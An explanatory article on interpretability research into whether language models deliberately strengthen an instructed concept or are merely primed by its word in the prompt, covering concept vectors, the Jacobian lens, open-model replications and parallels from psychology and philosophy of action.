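# When a language model is told to think about a concept: deliberate control or prompt priming?

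## How can anyone tell that a concept has grown stronger inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Between the prompt and each predicted piece, the network computes many intermediate values, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those values represent. Some of the values depend on requests that have no visible effect on the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reported that a concept grows stronger inside Claude when a person tells the model to "think about" it while writing an unrelated sentence. The model may be pursuing the goal that the instruction sets, or the concept may be stronger simply because its word appears in the prompt.

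Choosing between deliberate control and prompt priming requires some care with the word "stronger". Researchers can't observe a concept in a network directly, so they compare lists of numbers, and the two main ways of comparing them measure rather different things.

### How a word in the prompt reaches later positions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats "ook" and "edly" as separate tokens inside "crookedly" (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. The list at one position and one layer is called an activation. The running list at a position, which every layer reads and adds to, is called the residual stream.

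"Adds to" is literal. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the activation entering layer ℓ, and h_ℓ is the activation leaving it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term depends only on the numbers at that one position. At the start of the network, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

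The attention term is the only one that moves anything between positions. It comes from many small units, the attention heads, working side by side. At each position a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then takes a weighted mixture of what those positions hold and adds the result to the current residual stream. For a head at position t, the addition is

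W_O × Σ A(t, t′) W_V h(t′), summed over all positions t′ up to t,

where A(t, t′) is the weight that position t gives to position t′, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices that determine which part of the earlier activation the head copies and in what form it arrives. Copying runs forward only: the prompt can affect the reply, and the reply cannot reach back into the prompt.

Softmax, the function that produces the weights, turns any list of scores into positive numbers, so no available position gets a weight of exactly zero. If a head spread its weight evenly over 50 positions, a word at one of them would supply 2 percent of the mixture at the fiftieth. Real heads spread their weight far less evenly, but Lindsey suggests that some attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and so carry a trace of a prompt word to every later position. A word that appears once in a prompt can therefore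 leave a trace throughout the reply, whatever the prompt asked for, and any measurement of a concept's strength has to account for it.

### From a word to a direction

A concept such as aquariums usually spreads over many numbers in the list, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Treating a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of ups and downs across the whole list, therefore often works better than looking for one number that rises whenever the text concerns that concept. Barez and colleagues call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis and judge that the evidence favours a weak version of it, in which only some concepts behave like directions.

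A direction that stands for a concept, found by comparing activations on different prompts, is a concept vector. Lindsey's recipe for one is short:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums."
2. Record the activation at the last token before the reply begins, at a chosen layer.
3. Do the same for 100 other words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on) and average the results.
4. Subtract the average from the aquarium activation.

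The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as a user having asked for information and an answer coming next, and leaves what distinguishes aquariums from other topics. Lindsey made 50 such vectors. Adding one to a model's activations strongly enough pushes its replies toward the word, which is decent evidence that the vectors carry roughly the intended meaning. A vector may carry other meanings too. The recording is also made when the model is about to write about aquariums, so the vector may well mix the topic with preparation to discuss it.

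With a concept vector in hand, the question becomes how closely some other activation points the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Below, "representation strength" means this number for an activation and a concept vector.

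Suppose a toy network has three numbers per activation and the concept vector is v = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The dot product of the activation (2, −2, 1) with v is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the concept is absent. Adding v changes the activation to (3, 0, 3), which has a length of about 4.24. Its dot product with v is 3 + 0 + 6 = 9, so the cosine is 9 / (4.24 × 3), or about 0.71.

Suppose instead that the unrelated part had been twice as large, (4, −4, 2). Adding the same v gives (5, −2, 4). Its dot product with v is still 9, but its length is about 6.71, so the cosine drops to 0.45 even though the amount of the concept is the same. Cosine similarity measures a concept's share of the activation, which can fall when another part of the activation grows.

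### What to compare the number with

A cosine is hard to interpret on its own. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a value that would look negligible in the toy example may be a real signal. But activations are far from random, and other factors can raise the cosine. The activation may share a component with topic vectors in general that the subtraction failed to remove, and the sentence on the page may happen to be related to the concept.

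Lindsey therefore used the same recipe to build vectors for many unrelated control words, including islands, ice and telescopes, and measured the same activations against them. The spread of these values is the baseline. If the activations on "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" lie closer to the aquarium vector than to the control vectors, something has strengthened the concept of aquariums in particular. The baseline can't show whether the cause is deliberate control or prompt priming. The prompt names aquariums but none of the control words, so a value above baseline is expected under either explanation.

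Experimenters also need to keep the written text fixed. If a model wrote different sentences under different instructions, the activations would differ simply because the sentences did. One way to prevent this is to prefill the output. The experimenter writes all or the start of the reply, and the model processes those tokens as though it had produced them. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so a prefilled sentence produces the same activations as it would if the model had written it. Any difference between conditions must then come from the prompt.

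Prefilling has a drawback when the inserted text is out of character, because the insertion itself affects what happens inside the network. Lindsey found that models asked about an incongruous prefilled word typically answer that it was an accident. This matters little when the prompt has just told the model to copy out the prefilled sentence.

### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector is limited because the experimenter must choose the concept in advance and gets only a single number for it. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that starts from the activation and returns a list of words.

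A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For the J-lens, the inputs are the numbers in an activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. On any single prompt, this table mixes two things: the activation's general tendency to bring certain words about, and the particular use the network makes of it in that context. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over starting positions, over all later positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

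J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

That leaves one square matrix per layer. Applying it to an activation h gives the readout:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Reading from the inside out, J_ℓ h is an estimate of what the activation contributes to the final layer, with one matrix standing in for all the layers in between. The function norm rescales the result, as the model itself does before producing output. W_U converts it into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. (An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output step directly to h.)

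Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. The top word is the one that the activation would most dispose the model to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. It may not be the next word, or appear in the reply at all. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifts toward "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows filler such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" only after layer 26.

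A plausible word on a list is only weak evidence that the model is using that concept, since an activation can contain information that no later step uses. For stronger evidence, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a similar prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time. So the words on the list are often part of the calculation, though not always in a form the tool can manipulate.

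The lens can list only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts have no clear entry. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts carry lasting, abstract content only between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers track the next token.

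*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the noise in early layers. If activations followed a bell-shaped distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor of the average future final-layer activation. Real activations depart from that distribution and real layers are nonlinear, but the errors from both shrink as the layer under inspection gets closer to the output. The same analysis also qualifies the phrase "now or later". Most of the sensitivity falls on nearby tokens and a few influential positions, so the lens leans toward what the model might produce soon.

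### Two measures of the same concept

The J-lens also supplies directions, called J-lens vectors. Each is a row of the product W_U J_ℓ, a list of numbers belonging to one vocabulary token, and a researcher can compute its cosine similarity with an activation just as with a concept vector. There are more J-lens vectors than there are numbers in an activation, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of everything that can be built this way, not a region of the network. Any activation has a J-space part, which is the closest match that a few J-lens vectors can achieve, and a remainder. In their measurements, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations.

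They split concept vectors in the same way, after building them with Lindsey's method. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance, which here amounts to its squared length. A concept vector captures everything that distinguishes a topic from other topics at the moment of recording, and the J-lens captures only the small part of this that disposes the model to produce particular words.

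The two measures can give very different results. If 6.5 percent of a concept vector's squared length lies in its J-space part, an activation consisting of that part alone would have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the whole vector (the square root of 0.065). An activation consisting of the remainder alone would have a similarity of about 0.97, so by Lindsey's measure it would represent the concept almost perfectly, even though it lacks the part that the J-lens is built to find.

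The J-space part of a concept vector is small, but it has a disproportionate effect on what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to pick an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they replaced the chosen item's representation with another's. Swapping only the J-space parts of the concept vectors brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the remainders at the same magnitude. A rise in cosine similarity to a concept vector is therefore evidence that information about a topic is present, but weaker evidence that the model could put that information into words. A rise on the J-lens is more direct evidence that it could, but only for concepts that a single token can name.

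## What happens when a model is told to think about one thing while writing another?

Lindsey first published the "think about" experiment in October 2025, alongside three tests of whether Claude can detect or report its own internal states. In this deliberately simple task, the model copies out a short sentence while following an instruction to think about an unrelated word. The instruction should not affect the copy, so any effect has to show up in the activations.

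### Copying a sentence with aquariums in mind

The prompt is a single message with three parts. For the word "aquariums" and one of Lindsey's sentences, the parts are:

- Write "The painting hung crookedly on the wall."
- Think about aquariums while you write the sentence.
- Don't write anything else.

The comparison prompt is the same except that the middle part begins "Don't think about". Both prompts contain the word "aquariums" once, in almost the same place, and ask for the same sentence. If a prompt word left a trace at every later position regardless of the words around it, the two prompts should leave about equally strong traces.

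Lindsey recorded the activations on the tokens of the copied sentence and computed their cosine similarity with the word's concept vector. The 50 words range from objects such as trumpets and cameras to abstractions such as secrecy and peace, and Lindsey paired them at random with sentences from a list of 50. In a few of the 2,500 possible pairs, such as "bread" with "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", the sentence already involves the concept, so the concept would be strong under any instruction. These pairs are too rare to matter much, and they should have little effect on the difference between the two prompts because both always use the same sentence.

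In the aquariums example, Claude Opus 4.1 represented the concept strongly when told to think about it, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. When the model was told not to think about it, the representation was weaker but still slightly above zero. Lindsey also plotted results at the same layer for 16 randomly chosen pairs of word and sentence, and these varied a great deal. The concept's representation tended to spike on particular tokens and fall between them, with no obvious pattern to which tokens.

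Lindsey then averaged over tokens, words and sentences for nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. In all nine, the concept's representation was above baseline under "think" and stronger than under "don't think". In most of them, it was also above baseline under "don't think". The think/don't-think gap is the representation's strength under "think" minus its strength under "don't think". This gap typically opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed toward the last layer. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the instruction, while sentences that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller gap or none.

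The concept is present on the tokens of an unrelated sentence, and its strength there depends on what the prompt asks for. Lindsey finds its presence unsurprising, since attention probably carries traces of prompt words forward anyway. The difference in strength is harder to explain, because both prompts contain the word.

Lindsey also noticed that the earlier and less capable Claude models usually had the larger gap. This is the opposite of what you'd expect if deliberate control improved with general ability, but it's weak evidence either way. The nine models differ in many respects besides capability, including how Anthropic trained them after the initial stage of text prediction, which Lindsey lists as a limitation. A newer model could also add just as much of the concept to its activations and still show a smaller gap in cosine similarity, if those activations contained more unrelated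 content.

### The same test on open-weight models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but they can inspect those of open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. A 2026 replication covered 14 such models, from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. They came from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, and Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The replication used Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences, with each sentence prefilled as the model's reply. Under its fairly strict baseline, a concept counted as present only if its cosine similarity lay outside the range that covered 95 percent of the values for unrelated concepts.

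The replication first had to correct Gemma's activations, because a few of their numbers are enormous whatever the text is about, and these dominate the cosine. In the toy example, where the concept vector is (1, 2, 2), suppose the first number of every activation is about 100. The activation (100, 0, 0) then has a cosine of 0.33 with the concept vector, even without the concept added. Adding the whole concept vector gives (101, 2, 2) and raises the cosine only to 0.36. Subtracting the constant part, (100, 0, 0), leaves (1, 2, 2), which has a cosine of 1. For Gemma, the replication similarly subtracted the average activation over 50 plain copying prompts, which had no instruction to think about anything.

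Every model then showed the effect, including the smallest. The concept was above baseline under "think" and close to baseline, often slightly above it, under "don't think". To compare models, the replication took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by the gap's standard deviation across the 50 sentences. It searched the same number of evenly spaced depths in every model, so that deeper networks would not get more chances at a high value. The scaled gap showed no clear trend with size in either Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but with only a handful of models per family, a modest trend could easily have been missed. In Tulu 3, whose checkpoints from each stage of later training are public, the gap shrank after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answer in each pair that people or other models preferred. This happened at both sizes, but in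 only one family.

A larger comparison suggests a similar pattern with model size. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran the copying task on 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using ten concepts and 50 neutral sentences. The models wrote the copies themselves, and the researchers discarded any trial in which the copy strayed too far from the original.

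They made two changes that affect what the results mean. One was to add a third prompt with the request for the sentence but no instruction about any concept. This let them compare the same concept with and without the instruction, whereas Lindsey compared one concept with others under the same prompt.

The other change was to the measure. They used the projection of the activation onto the concept vector, which is the cosine multiplied by the activation's length:

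p = |a| cos(a, v)

The projection measures the amount of the concept in an activation, not its share. Each concept's score is its average projection under "think about" minus its average under no instruction, divided by the standard deviation across sentences under no instruction. A score of 5 means the instruction raised the concept by five times its ordinary variation from sentence to sentence. The researchers averaged the scores over the ten concepts at each layer and kept the highest average. For "do not think about", they used the same method but reversed the subtraction, so a positive score means the concept fell below its no-instruction level.

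The table gives the scores for nine of the 25 models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Rise under "think about" | Fall under "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 7.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 7.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 5.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GLM 4.6V | 106 | 16.06 | 0.15 |
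| GLM 5.2 | 744 | 7.11 | −0.13 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The rise is large in nearly every model, but it doesn't track model size. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scores about twice as high as a Llama model fifty times as large. A model's age seems to matter more than its size. Kowalski and colleagues combined these two scores with four others into an overall measure of control, and within most families the newer models scored lower. That fits Lindsey's observation about the older Claude models, though nobody has shown what causes the pattern. Kowalski and colleagues mention training for step-by-step reasoning as one possible cause.

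They conclude that every model they tested can strengthen a concept on command. That seems generous for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its score of 0.83 may mean very little, because picking the best layer pushes a score above zero even when there is no effect, as they warn in their appendix. The effect seems nearly universal, though a few recent models show it faintly or perhaps not at all.

The results in the right-hand column differ from Lindsey's. In most Claude models the concept stayed above baseline under "don't think", whereas in most models here it returns roughly to where it would have been if the prompt had never named it. The best-layer rule explains some of this difference, since a concept can dip to its no-instruction level at one layer and stay above it at others. The choice of measure also explains some of it. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine in the later layers stays above the no-instruction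 level under "do not think about", as in Claude, but the activations also get shorter, so the product of cosine and length ends up near the baseline. Whether the instruction "worked" in that model depends on which measure one uses, and neither is obviously the right one.

### How finely the instruction works

Besides telling models to think or not think about a concept, Kowalski and colleagues asked them to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. They checked whether the measured strengths followed the same order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both rounded to 1.00, and most of the other models scored above 0.7. GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.38. The correlation ignores the size of the steps, so a model could score 1 with differences too small to matter. Telling models to "think intensely" raised the concept's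 measured strength further in some of them but was less dependable than using numbers.

Other instructions told the model to think about a concept, such as bread, only at the beginning of the sentence, only once in the middle, or only at the end. In Gemma 3 27B, each of these strengthened the concept in the requested third of the sentence, compared with a plain "think about". The effect was largest for the end instruction, with a steep rise over the final third. Models varied widely, and GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 27B barely responded.

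When told to think about a concept only at a particular layer, no model concentrated the concept there. Kowalski and colleagues doubt that models should be expected to do this, since the concept grows mainly in the deeper half of the network and a layer cannot change earlier ones.

The effect responds to "don't", and in many models also to a number and to a rough position in the text. The word's presence in the prompt can't explain this by itself. But these requests are also written in the prompt, and later positions can attend to "4 out of 4" or "at the end" just as they can attend to "bread". A graded response therefore shows that the network combines the concept with the words around it, but doesn't show that the network is pursuing a goal.

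The same data show which kinds of token had the largest rise, a question Lindsey left open. Averaged across 20 of the models, the rise was largest on punctuation and on determiners such as "the" and "a", and smaller on words with more content. The trace of the concept that remained under "do not think about" was also strongest on punctuation and determiners. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that a comma has more spare capacity than a content word, whose activation must hold what the copy requires. This is a sensible guess, and it might explain some of the spikes in Claude. Most models still showed a reasonable rise on the kind of token where the effect was weakest.

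### Imagining one object while describing another

The tests so far used only text. In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues included a short additional test with pictures in *Did I See It or Think It?*, a study of artificially inserted concepts. Their main model was again Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and accepts images as well as text. The model was given a picture of one object and wrote a fixed sentence about it, such as "This is a photo of a dog." The prompt either told it to imagine some other object, told it not to think about that object, or added nothing.

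They repeated this for 150 objects, building the concept vectors with Lindsey's method. "Imagine" strengthened the object's representation throughout the second half of the network. At the layers they examined from 37 to 61, the representation was stronger under "imagine" than under "do not think about" for 95 to 99 percent of the objects. As a check, they measured a third object that the instruction did not concern. Its representation was stronger under "imagine" in 35 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the layer, where chance would give about 50. So the instruction didn't simply strengthen the representations of objects in general.

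The percentages show how consistently the difference runs in one direction, so even a tiny difference that never reversed would score near 100. The two prompts are also less closely matched than Lindsey's. One says "imagine" and the other "think about", so some of the difference could come from the change of verb rather than the word "not".

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also made a second set of concept vectors from pictures. They showed the model an image of each object, averaged the activations over the image positions, and subtracted the average for all the objects. Vectors recorded while the model processes a picture should contain less of the preparation to write that may be mixed into Lindsey's vectors, which makes this test more useful than another replication. With the picture-based vectors, "imagine" still came out ahead for 85 to 93 percent of concepts at layers 37 to 53.

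The two kinds of vector are related, however, and grow more alike with depth. The text vector closest to an object's picture vector belonged to the same object in 33 percent of cases at layer 37 and 67 percent at layer 53. The picture-based result therefore partly repeats the text-based result, though the overlap at layer 37 is far from complete.

### Control without introspection

Lindsey's paper is about introspective awareness, which it defines strictly. A model must describe some aspect of its internal state, and the description must meet four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written and could read back. Finally, the network must represent the fact that it is in that state before the model describes it.

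The copying task cannot meet these conditions, because the model only writes a sentence about a painting and never describes its own internal state. Lindsey acknowledges this, and expects the mechanisms here to be very different from those in the tests of self-report. The paper includes the experiment to give a fuller picture of what models can do with their internal states.

Lindsey also concedes that there may be a simpler explanation. The model may be preparing to write about aquariums, as it would if the prompt had asked for a sentence about them, and the concept may grow stronger as a by-product. The line "Don't write anything else" is meant to discourage this but cannot rule it out. By Lindsey's account, then, changing an internal state on request may not require introspective awareness.

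## What would count as deliberate control, and what as priming?

Lindsey describes the copying task as a test of "intentional control". Whether the control is intentional depends on why the model's representation of the concept grows stronger. On the Control reading, this happens because the model is pursuing the goal of representing the concept, while on the Priming reading, it happens because later positions attend to the concept's word in the prompt.

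On both the Control and Priming readings, the model has to get the concept from the prompt, just as a person told to think about aquariums has to hear the word "aquariums" to comply. Tracing the concept back to the prompt therefore doesn't refute the Control reading. The instruction's effect doesn't refute the Priming reading either, since the instruction is also part of the prompt. The two readings differ on what happens between the model reading the word and the concept becoming active.

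### Trivial control and explicit control

Lindsey sets aside a "trivial sense" in which every model controls its representations, since its parameters determine them. In this sense, even a stray trace of a prompt word is under the model's control. Lindsey is looking for something more explicit, comparable to people's intentional control over some of their mental processes. But the copying task is easier to pass than this comparison suggests, because a network would pass if it had merely learned to copy more from words that follow "think about" than from words that follow "don't think about".

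Philosophers of action usually require more for control than a response to instructions. Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), points out that a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement serves a purpose, and a mechanism in the body regulates it, but the person isn't guiding it. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the wheel or the brake, but is still guiding the car because they are ready to step in if it strays. Guidance in this sense depends on what would happen if something went wrong, so it's hard to detect in an experiment where nothing does. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control* (2014), similarly ties control to how reliably an agent can match its behaviour to its intention across varied circumstances.

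Deliberate control is harder to identify in thinking than in driving, even in people. Galen Strawson argues in *Mental Ballistics* (2003) that the deliberate part of thinking is mostly preparation, in which a person turns their mind to a topic, and that the thoughts then come by themselves. If he is right, someone who deliberately thinks about aquariums still relies on association for most of the resulting thoughts. An associative process inside a language model would then be compatible with control, provided that the model starts the process to serve a goal and would correct it to serve that goal.

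### From copying to metacognition

"Control" and "priming" are better treated as the two ends of a scale than as a pair of boxes. The scale has four steps:

1. Indiscriminate copying. Later positions pick up a trace of the word whatever the prompt says about it.
2. Context-dependent retrieval. Later positions pick up more or less of the word depending on what the prompt says about it.
3. Goal-directed control. The model strengthens the concept because of what doing so would achieve, and can reach the same state by different routes.
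4. Metacognitive control. The model changes an internal state by means of information about that state.

Copying and retrieval fit the Priming reading because in both, the concept comes from later positions attending to its word. Goal-directed and metacognitive control fit the Control reading.

Indiscriminate copying could explain why a trace of the concept often remains under "don't think", but not the gap between the "think" and "don't think" conditions. That gap could come from context-dependent retrieval or goal-directed control. The Priming reading is quite plausible here because any competent language model has to retrieve selectively. Given the request "Write about bread, not fish", it has to draw on one noun more than the other when it writes, and we can explain that without assuming that it manages its own thoughts.

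A model may also represent a concept strongly because it is keeping track of its task. In an online discussion of such experiments, the commenter agastya says the activation for "bread" plausibly encodes both the meaning of bread and its relevance to the user's current request. A waiter carrying an order for fish has fish in mind without having set out to think about it. Likewise, a model that accurately represents its instructions might represent a concept strongly, and more strongly when told to think about it more intensely, without regulating the strength of that representation.

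Goal-directed control would require the concept's strength to depend on outcomes. Psychologists test for this in animals by changing how much an outcome is worth, or whether it still depends on the animal's behaviour. Control would also require some flexibility about means, which William James illustrated in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) with iron filings and Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo finds a way round or over a wall to reach Juliet. For a language model, a comparable obstacle might be a prompt that describes a glass tank for keeping fish without naming it, or an intervention that stops later positions from attending to "aquariums". If the concept still reached its usual strength from some other source, copying the word could not be the whole explanation.

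Even then, the line between retrieval and goal pursuit would not be sharp. Training might give a network separate retrieval habits for commands, promises, threats and descriptions, and a large enough collection of habits would look flexible. The case for a goal is stronger when the behavior appears in a wider range of situations, and when those situations are less like anything in the training text. Researchers can't distinguish a habit from a goal by testing a single prompt format, however striking the result.

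Metacognitive control also requires using information about one's own mental state. A person told to think about aquariums can picture fish without ever checking how vivid the picture is, but someone who notices their mind wandering and brings it back is using such information. A language model would do the equivalent if some process in it detected that the aquarium concept had become weak and strengthened it for that reason. An experimenter could look for such a process by weakening the concept artificially. Recovery alone would not be enough evidence, because later layers might just retrieve the word again as they always do. The size of the correction would have to depend on how weak the concept had become.

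In a definition of metacognitive control, "information about that state" has to mean information about the particular concept. Otherwise the definition would include ordinary processing, because language models routinely rescale an activation according to its overall size, which already changes an internal state using information about that state. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, finds a similar problem in a definition of introspection by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish. They say a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. Zakharova objects that this describes self-regulation, which is common in complex systems that clearly don't introspect. Likewise, even a model that met the narrower condition for metacognitive control would have shown regulation, not self-knowledge.

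### Setting an expectation against an association

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in people decades ago. When a person reads "nurse" faster after "doctor", the first word may have activated the second automatically, or the person may have been expecting a related word. James Neely separated the two in a 1977 experiment in which automatic activation and expectation favored different words.

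Participants saw a word, the prime, followed by a string of letters, the target, and decided as fast as they could whether the target was a real word. Neely told them to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime "body". On most trials with a real word, a part of a building did appear, but occasionally a part of the body, such as "heart", appeared instead. The instructed expectation therefore conflicted with the ordinary association between "body" and "heart". Some trials used a row of Xs as a neutral prime for comparison.

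The result depended on timing. When the target appeared 250 milliseconds after the prime, participants responded faster than in the neutral condition to "heart" but not to "door". When the gap was 700 milliseconds or more, they responded faster to "door" and slower to "heart" than in the neutral condition. The association acted quickly and regardless of the instruction, while the expectation took longer to build and slowed responses to anything that didn't fit it.

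Psychologists use "priming" more broadly than the Priming reading does. In a research summary on the University at Albany's website, Neely attributes priming to three mechanisms: activation that spreads automatically through memory, a strategic expectancy, and a check, after the target appears, of whether its meaning matches the prime's. The strategic expectancy is close to what the Control reading describes. The Priming reading here covers only effects that arise from later positions attending to the word, without a goal.

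The timing result has no clear counterpart in a transformer, the type of network behind these models. Every position can attend to the prompt word directly, and a fixed number of layers runs at each one, so there is no short interval when an automatic process has finished and a deliberate one hasn't begun. It is easier to adapt the test that sets an instruction against a word's usual association. An experimenter could tell a model that "bread" will stand for the sea and then ask it to think about bread. If the model's representation of the sea grew stronger and its representation of bread didn't, the instruction would have overridden the usual association. The prompt would still name the sea, so this would be evidence against indiscriminate copying but not against a more sophisticated form of retrieval.

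### Trying to and trying not to

Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, introduced in 1991, uses opposition between processes to estimate how much each contributes. *What Mistakes Disclose* (Payne, 2008) describes its use in a memory experiment. People study a list of words and later complete stems such as "wat–", which could become "water". Under the inclusion instruction, they try to complete the stem with a word from the list, or with the first word that comes to mind if they can't. Under the exclusion instruction, they give the first word that comes to mind but must avoid any word they remember from the list.

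Let C be the probability that a person deliberately recollects the studied word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, the word appears if recollection succeeds, and also if recollection fails but the word comes to mind anyway. Under exclusion, the word appears only if recollection fails and it comes to mind anyway. Writing I and E for the probabilities that it appears:

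I = C + A(1 − C)

E = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = I − E, and rearranging the second gives A = E / (1 − C).

Suppose, as an invented example, that people produce a studied word for 80 percent of stems when they try to and for 30 percent when they try not to. Then C = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so they deliberately recollect half of the words, and A = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so 60 percent of the words would come to mind without any effort to recall them. The 30 percent alone would understate the automatic influence by half, because people trying to avoid studied words leave out the ones they recollect, including some that would have come to mind automatically.

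*In Defense of Functional Independence*, a 1997 paper by Jacoby, Ian Begg and Jeffrey Toth, gives real estimates of C and A. When people studied the words with full attention, C was 0.25 and A was 0.47. When they studied with divided attention, C fell to zero and A hardly changed, at 0.46. In the equations, these values imply that people who studied with full attention gave a studied word about 60 percent of the time when trying to and 35 percent when trying not to. With divided attention, both figures were 46 percent, so the instruction made no difference and people gave more of the words they were meant to avoid.

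The estimates of A assume that the two processes are statistically independent, meaning that a word is just as likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this assumption fails because some words are memorable in both ways. C is 0.5 as before, but 80 percent of the recollected words would also come to mind automatically, compared with 40 percent of the others. The true value of A is still 0.6. Under exclusion, however, people produce only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the studied words, so the formula gives A = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is a third too low. The estimate of C remains correct, because people produce 0.7 of the studied words under inclusion, and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

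Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, challenged the assumption, and the 1997 paper was part of Jacoby's defence of it. That dispute matters less for language models, because cosine similarities aren't probabilities and the formula for A has no direct meaning for them. The subtraction does carry over. The think/don't-think gap looks very much like I − E, and it would be natural to call it a measure of control.

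But the subtraction assumes that the automatic part is equally strong under both instructions. If a system has no deliberate control, C = 0. But if "think about" makes its automatic retrieval succeed 80 percent of the time and "don't think about" makes it succeed 30 percent of the time, then I = 0.8 and E = 0.3, and the formula gives C = 0.5 even though the true value is 0. Context-dependent retrieval would produce this kind of gap, so the gap can't be used to rule it out.

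Payne acknowledges that the processes the procedure labels "automatic" and "controlled" may not deserve those names. Researchers have to check the labels by finding manipulations that ought to affect one process and not the other. Divided attention, time pressure and older age all strongly affect the controlled use of memory, while the automatic part depends more on how easily a word comes to mind. Similar checks would be informative for language models. If a demanding second task shrank the gap between "think" and "don't think" but didn't change the trace under "don't think", that would suggest two processes, though not that one of them was pursuing a goal.

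### Imagining tennis in a brain scanner

The closest precedent for the dispute over language models is a neurology study, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a young woman who showed no outward sign of awareness five months after a road accident. They scanned her brain with functional MRI while asking her at some points to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which is involved in imagining coordinated movements. Imagining the walk activated regions including the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in navigation. Her results were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers. Owen and colleagues concluded that she was conscious and had decided to cooperate.

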